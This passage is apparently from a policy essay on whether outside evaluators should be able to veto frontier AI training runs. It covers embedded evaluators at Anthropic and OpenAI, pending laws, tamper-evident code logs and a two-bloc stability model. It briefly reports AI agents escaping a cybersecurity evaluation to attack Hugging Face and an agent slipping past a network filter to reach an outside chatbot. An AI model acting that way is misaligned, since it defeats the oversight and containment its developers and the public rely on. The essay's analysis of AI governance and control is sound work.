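Looking for hidden clusters takes registries, power readings and inspectors, whether or not outsiders have a vote. If inspectors will be on site anyway, a developer could reasonably ask why outsiders also need a veto. By late 2026 two frontier developers had let outside evaluators in, and neither had given them the power to stop a training run.

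### Evaluators inside the building

In October 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave company hardware, office space and access to its internal systems to six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Reuters reported that they have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can question these in public as long as it doesn't reveal the withheld information.

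METR is in the highest of three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, study a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators placing permanent inspectors in the largest banks. But a bank inspector works for an agency that can order the bank to change what it does. METR can advise and publish, and Anthropic chose METR.

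Another METR project at Anthropic gives some idea of what inspection without a veto produces. Over 11 weeks, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the supporting evidence METR had found most informative.

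Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but raised the fair concern that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

METR also reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" already looked crossed. McCandlish said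 Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood.

Anthropic was therefore free to decide what to do about the finding. In a voting scheme, the voters could have refused the next run because of it. But they would have needed METR's level of access to judge the finding, because the published version leaves out most of the evidence.

OpenAI has been more restrictive. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Later that month OpenAI published principles for outside assessors, including time for the company to fix problems before publication, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with four organisations:

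- Apollo Research has six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They are studying whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions.
- Transluce has a six-week pilot, which Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes as a review of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date, using saved versions of the model and records from the monitoring system.
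- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms under which Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can say when OpenAI declines to confirm something. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the outside team and can choose which staff they speak to. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomed the voluntary pilots but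 thought they fell short of Altman's promise.

METR's part of the pilot is the closest to a vote because it concerns one large run, but METR will examine a run that OpenAI has already authorised.

### Who can order a run to stop?

No arrangement in force in early December 2026 appears to give an outsider a standing right to refuse a training run. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI voluntarily signed the White House accord of September, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. But the accord gives an assessor who finds those controls inadequate no power to halt anything. According to California Insider's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models*, an executive order from June expressly doesn't authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance for new models.

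State laws go further on disclosure. California's SB-53 makes large developers publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. In a passage on transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office groups SB-53 with New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB-315 as frontier safety laws. An auditor could report that a developer had broken its own rules, but the training run would continue until the developer, a regulator or a court stopped it. In the EU, Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Those measures keep a finished model off the European market but don't apply to a training run inside a data centre.

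The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the US House of Representatives, would come much closer to a veto. A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would have to retain a licensed verifier and give it access to unredacted records at any time. If the verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend the model's development, deployment or internal use.

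The inspector would therefore raise the alarm and an elected government's official would make the decision, which seems a sensible division. But if the government did nothing, the run could resume, whereas in a voting scheme with expiring credentials, inaction would stop it. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only by making a fresh finding. The developer could also demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order.

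Each violation of an order would carry a fine of up to $10 million a day. One violation lasting the full 90 days could cost up to $900 million, which a company that spends $10 billion on AI might be able to afford. Wilful violations would also be crimes, which executives would probably find harder to treat as a business expense. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary, describes the bill as mainly a visibility measure with "a big stick" attached.

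The bill hasn't become law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that its sponsors introduced it on 23 July and the House referred it to committee the same day. By 18 November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so unless this one passes by early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues wrote on 1 December in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that the shape of any AI legislation was still unclear.

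Other proposals differ in what they would stop. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow models it considers too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Companies would have to build the technical means to comply, which might eventually help a voting scheme too. A framework from Senator Maria Cantwell would require independent audits before release, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. It would therefore not affect a model that a developer trained and used only internally. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency existed.

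Courts are another possible check. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November over what the state's attorney general called 80 incidents of "loss of control". A judge might order OpenAI to stop some activity, but such a lawsuit comes after the incidents and could easily outlast a training run.

### OpenAI's restart in August 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused part of its reinforcement-learning training for two weeks, and that its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold. OpenAI needed no outsider's agreement to restart that run, which it did on 28 August, by its own account in *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

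The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) lists how quickly to resume training and evaluation among the decisions OpenAI's employees made during the incident. It argues that OpenAI's nonprofit parent must answer for these decisions, because state attorneys general had secured commitments about them and had left the nonprofit in control of them. The nonprofit may therefore have had the authority to keep the run on hold, but it isn't an outsider in the way a government or an auditor would be.

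Suppose instead that five independent voters had held keys to the cluster, with four approvals needed for a large run. Their vote would have added nothing to the original hold, which OpenAI imposed on itself, but it would have mattered at the restart. The run could not have resumed until four voters approved, so OpenAI would have had to show them what it had fixed. METR's report on the attack came out on 26 August, two days before the restart, and the voters could have insisted on a week to study it. Any two could have withheld approval until OpenAI added a specific safeguard, such as closer monitoring of messages between agents. The ledger would also have shown who approved the restart and when, which might have made the voters more careful.

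A vote couldn't have given the outside researchers better information. Mother Jones reports that they had six days on site. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which the researchers said have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, acknowledged that the team lacked good ways to understand what many agents working together were doing. The voters would probably all have relied on the team's report.

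A vote on training runs also wouldn't have prevented the July attack, because the attack came from an evaluation. The voters would have needed authority over large tests as well. Only network keys or chip licences could have held the run back in August, because OpenAI presumably already had a readable copy of the model the run started from.

The voters also could not have been sure how the model would behave after they approved the run. On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported that month. Approved software could have produced a valid attestation throughout such an incident, because attestation doesn't cover what the model learns to do. OpenAI stopped the affected run and then paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Anthropic had also paused some of its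 riskier training environments for several weeks that summer.

These pauses suggest that developers stop on their own when an incident is recent and other people know about it. Disagreement seems more likely over when to restart, because the commercial cost of waiting grows every week.

A veto adds to inspection only when the voters would refuse and the developer would otherwise go ahead. Suppose that 10 of 100 decisions to restart would lead to serious harm, that inspectors recognise six of those ten, and that the developer heeds four of the six warnings. Inspection alone prevents four harmful restarts, and a veto prevents all six. The four that inspectors miss go ahead either way. If the voters also wrongly refuse one in 20 of the 90 safe restarts, the veto blocks four or five safe restarts in return for preventing two more harmful ones. That could be a very good trade if the harm is a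 catastrophe and a poor one if it is a brief outage.

These numbers are made up, but they illustrate how improving inspectors' access might achieve as much as adding a veto. If better access let the inspectors recognise nine of the ten dangerous cases, and the developer still heeded two-thirds of the warnings, inspection alone would prevent six, as many as the veto did when inspectors had less access.

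### A log that nobody can block

A middle option lets outsiders see every version of the code the cluster runs but not refuse any of them. The transparency services described earlier for CCF work this way. Certificate Transparency, which protects connections to websites, is a widely used precedent. The firms that issue certificates of a website's identity record them in public logs, and major browsers reject certificates that lack proof of logging. A website's owner can watch the logs for certificates they never requested. This makes a false certificate hard to use in secret, though it doesn't prevent an issuer from making one.

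On a training cluster, the process could be:

1. The developer submits the hash of each new version and gets a receipt. The log's operator can't refuse an entry because it dislikes the code.
2. A server receives its hourly credential only if its attestation matches a hash that has a receipt.
3. Anyone can download the log's latest signed root and check that the log has only grown since the previous one, with no earlier entry changed or removed.
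4. An evaluator with access to the source code compiles it and checks that the result has the hash in the log.

A dishonest log operator could keep two logs and show the public the one that omits an entry. To prevent this, several independent witnesses could sign each new root after checking that it extends the last one they saw. The servers could then accept a receipt only if enough witnesses had signed its root. The witnesses would not need to understand AI or have access to the developer's code.

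With a log, outsiders could have seen when OpenAI registered a new version in the August case and when the cluster began to run it. METR could have said whether it was the version its researchers had examined. Without a log, an evaluator who reviews the code on Monday has to take the developer's word that the same code is running on Friday. The log would not have shown whether the new safeguards were good enough.

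A compulsory delay would make the log more useful. If three days had to pass between an entry and its first use, evaluators could object before the run started, and the developer would have to decide whether to go ahead despite a public warning. Urgent patches could skip the delay, with the exception recorded in the log. Daily changes to training code are much less of a problem for a log than for a vote, because nobody has to respond to each entry. Nobody can block the run to extract concessions, and it never has to wait for a voter who is ill.

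The log relies entirely on the developer's fear of exposure. It also needs the same hardware as a vote, or the developer could bypass it. But a developer that intends to comply could start a log now for the parts of its cluster that support attestation, and a badly designed log would at worst produce an uninformative record.

### Two blocs and two kinds of agreement

Aarne and Petrie compare inspection and enforcement in agreements between states. Under a verification-based agreement, states use the guarantee processors to prove that they are following agreed norms, but the chips don't block violations. If one state breaks the norms, the others have to respond by other means, probably by abandoning the norms too. Under a ruleset-based agreement, the chips enforce the rules, and changing them requires signatures from all or most participants.

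One model for comparing the stability of these agreements has two rival blocs, each of which can cooperate or secretly defect. Cooperation is worth 1 to each bloc, winning an AI race is worth W, and losing is worth 0, as is a catastrophe that harms both. If the race has a chance p of ending in catastrophe, and the first bloc to defect otherwise wins with probability q, defecting is worth W × (1 − p) × q on average. The agreement is stable when this is less than 1.

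Their main example sets W at 1.5, which assumes that states value winning only moderately more than the present balance of power. They set p at 10%, partly because the median respondent in a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, and an uncoordinated race would presumably be riskier. A bloc then gains from defecting only if its chance of winning exceeds 1 ÷ (1.5 × 0.9), or 74%. The result depends heavily on W:

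| Value of winning (W) | Chance of catastrophe (p) | Highest q at which the agreement holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 3 | 10% | 37% |

The last row is an addition to their examples. With evenly matched blocs, q is about 50% even if the other side detects the defection immediately, so at that value of winning no speed of detection would be enough. (Aarne and Petrie also write that cooperation is stable for any q once p exceeds 1/W. Their own formula gives 1 − 1/W, which is a third when W is 1.5 and two-thirds when W is 3.)

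The two kinds of agreement differ mainly in q. Under verification, a bloc that catches its rival cheating can redirect its own unrestricted chips the same day, which keeps q near 50%. Under a ruleset, a bloc that has secretly found a way around the rules can race ahead while its rival's chips are still locked. If that raised q to 85%, defection would be worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.85, or about 1.15, and the agreement would fail. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect verification to be more stable in most cases, provided it deals with the risks that led to the agreement. They make an exception for cases where breaking the rules for a few hours could give one side a decisive advantage, but don't find that particularly plausible at present.

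A weakness of verification is that when an agreement collapses, both sides have large amounts of unrestricted computing power that they can immediately put to dangerous uses. In the model, this higher p makes the agreement more stable by making defection less attractive, but it also makes a collapse worse. Among other simplifications, the model treats defeat by a rival as being as bad as a nuclear war, which probably makes racing look less tempting than it would be for a real state.

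### One company and its overseers

The argument for verification doesn't carry over well to a single developer. Among states, verification works because each side can respond to a violation by using its own chips. Neither METR nor an audit firm has a frontier cluster to switch on if Anthropic breaks a promise. A regulator can respond only through fines, lawsuits or restrictions, all of which take time.

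Enforcement also looks relatively better for one company than for two blocs, because the main objection to it is weaker. Between blocs, the danger is that one breaks out of the ruleset while its rival's chips stay locked. If a lone developer breaks out, the voters lose control of the run but don't fall behind, because they weren't racing the developer. They end up roughly where inspection alone would have left them, apart from the money spent on the locks and any false confidence in them.

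This changes again if several developers accept the same scheme. A company that found a flaw in the shared design could train freely while its competitors waited for signatures. If its competitors suspected this, they might start looking for flaws too. Aarne and Petrie's worry about one-sided failure therefore applies fully to an industry-wide scheme.

With a single developer, inspection works only if the expected penalty exceeds the gain from cheating. Suppose a forbidden run would bring in an extra $2 billion and the developer expects an 80% chance of being caught. The penalty would then have to exceed $2.5 billion to make cheating unprofitable. The FRONTIER Act's $900 million would not be enough by itself, though the threat of prosecution or the loss of customers could make up the difference. With a working veto, the developer would also have to defeat the hardware, which would cost more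 money and involve more people who might talk.

Inspection without a veto is harder for the overseers to abuse. Aarne and Petrie point out that verification gives governments no direct new power to restrict anyone, and that chip owners would always know what they were disclosing and could refuse an illegal demand. This would reassure a developer that distrusts its government.

### Why would a developer accept a binding veto?

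A developer's easiest course is to invite inspectors, take credit for openness and keep the final decision. It would need a strong reason to give outsiders a veto.

A developer might grant outsiders a veto to gain credibility. Anthropic was preparing for a stock-market listing in November, and OpenAI faced a state lawsuit. Outsiders' approval is more convincing if they could have refused it. But investors might worry about a body that can halt the company's main product. A developer's leaders might also want a veto as a safeguard if they expect commercial pressure to weaken their own judgement. OpenAI's experience with assessors suggests that they would have to act quickly. Altman promised employee-like access on 12 September, but the terms OpenAI announced two months later were considerably narrower.

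Competition is the main reason to refuse outsiders a veto. If one developer waits for votes and the others don't, it falls behind, and the most dangerous run may happen elsewhere. In principle, developers could address this by all accepting the same condition. After Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary slowdown in September, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the idea, according to The Indian Express, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it. However, supporting a slowdown is a much smaller commitment than giving outsiders a veto.

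The two-bloc model also gives reasons to doubt that reciprocity would keep companies in an agreement. If the winner in AI takes most of the market, W could well be 3 or more, and the table shows that an agreement between equals would then fail even with instant detection. A leader has less reason to join than an equal would. With an 80% chance of winning, W at 1.5 and p at 10%, racing is worth 1.08, slightly more than cooperating. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the trailing state could offer the leader concessions. On these numbers, a concession would have to add a little over 8% to the value of cooperation. A government might offer a company something similar, such as protection from some lawsuits over runs that the voters had approved. If the chance of catastrophe were 20% instead of 10%, racing would be worth 0.96 and the leader would join without any concession.

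A contract could bind a single developer without waiting for its rivals, but how well it does so depends on the other party. OpenAI's agreements with Apollo and Transluce last for months or weeks, and OpenAI can decline to renew them. A lender or a cloud host has more leverage. For example, a loan agreement could make the debt due immediately if the developer trained without approval. But lenders mainly want repayment, and might waive the condition if the unapproved run looked profitable. State attorneys general may be better counterparties, since their income doesn't depend on the developer. The commitments they obtained from OpenAI show that a company will accept some legal limits on its safety decisions when it needs permission for something else, as OpenAI did for its restructuring.

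Law is the most promising of the three because it can bind all domestic competitors on the same day, though not foreign ones. It could also require the hardware, so that the developer couldn't just pay the fine and continue. But the FRONTIER Act might make a standing veto harder to create. According to the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a federal body could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only through emergency orders, and states couldn't impose new duties on developers for outside auditing or verification. A federal agency could still inspect, but it probably couldn't refuse its signature on those grounds without following the order procedure.

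A developer might be more willing to accept a narrow veto that applied only to restarting after a serious incident. The veto would have no effect in a normal month. After an incident, the developer has usually stopped already and needs to persuade customers and regulators that it is safe to continue, so outside approval would be most useful to it then. But the developer would also have a reason to describe incidents as minor, so the evaluators in the building would have to decide which incidents are serious.
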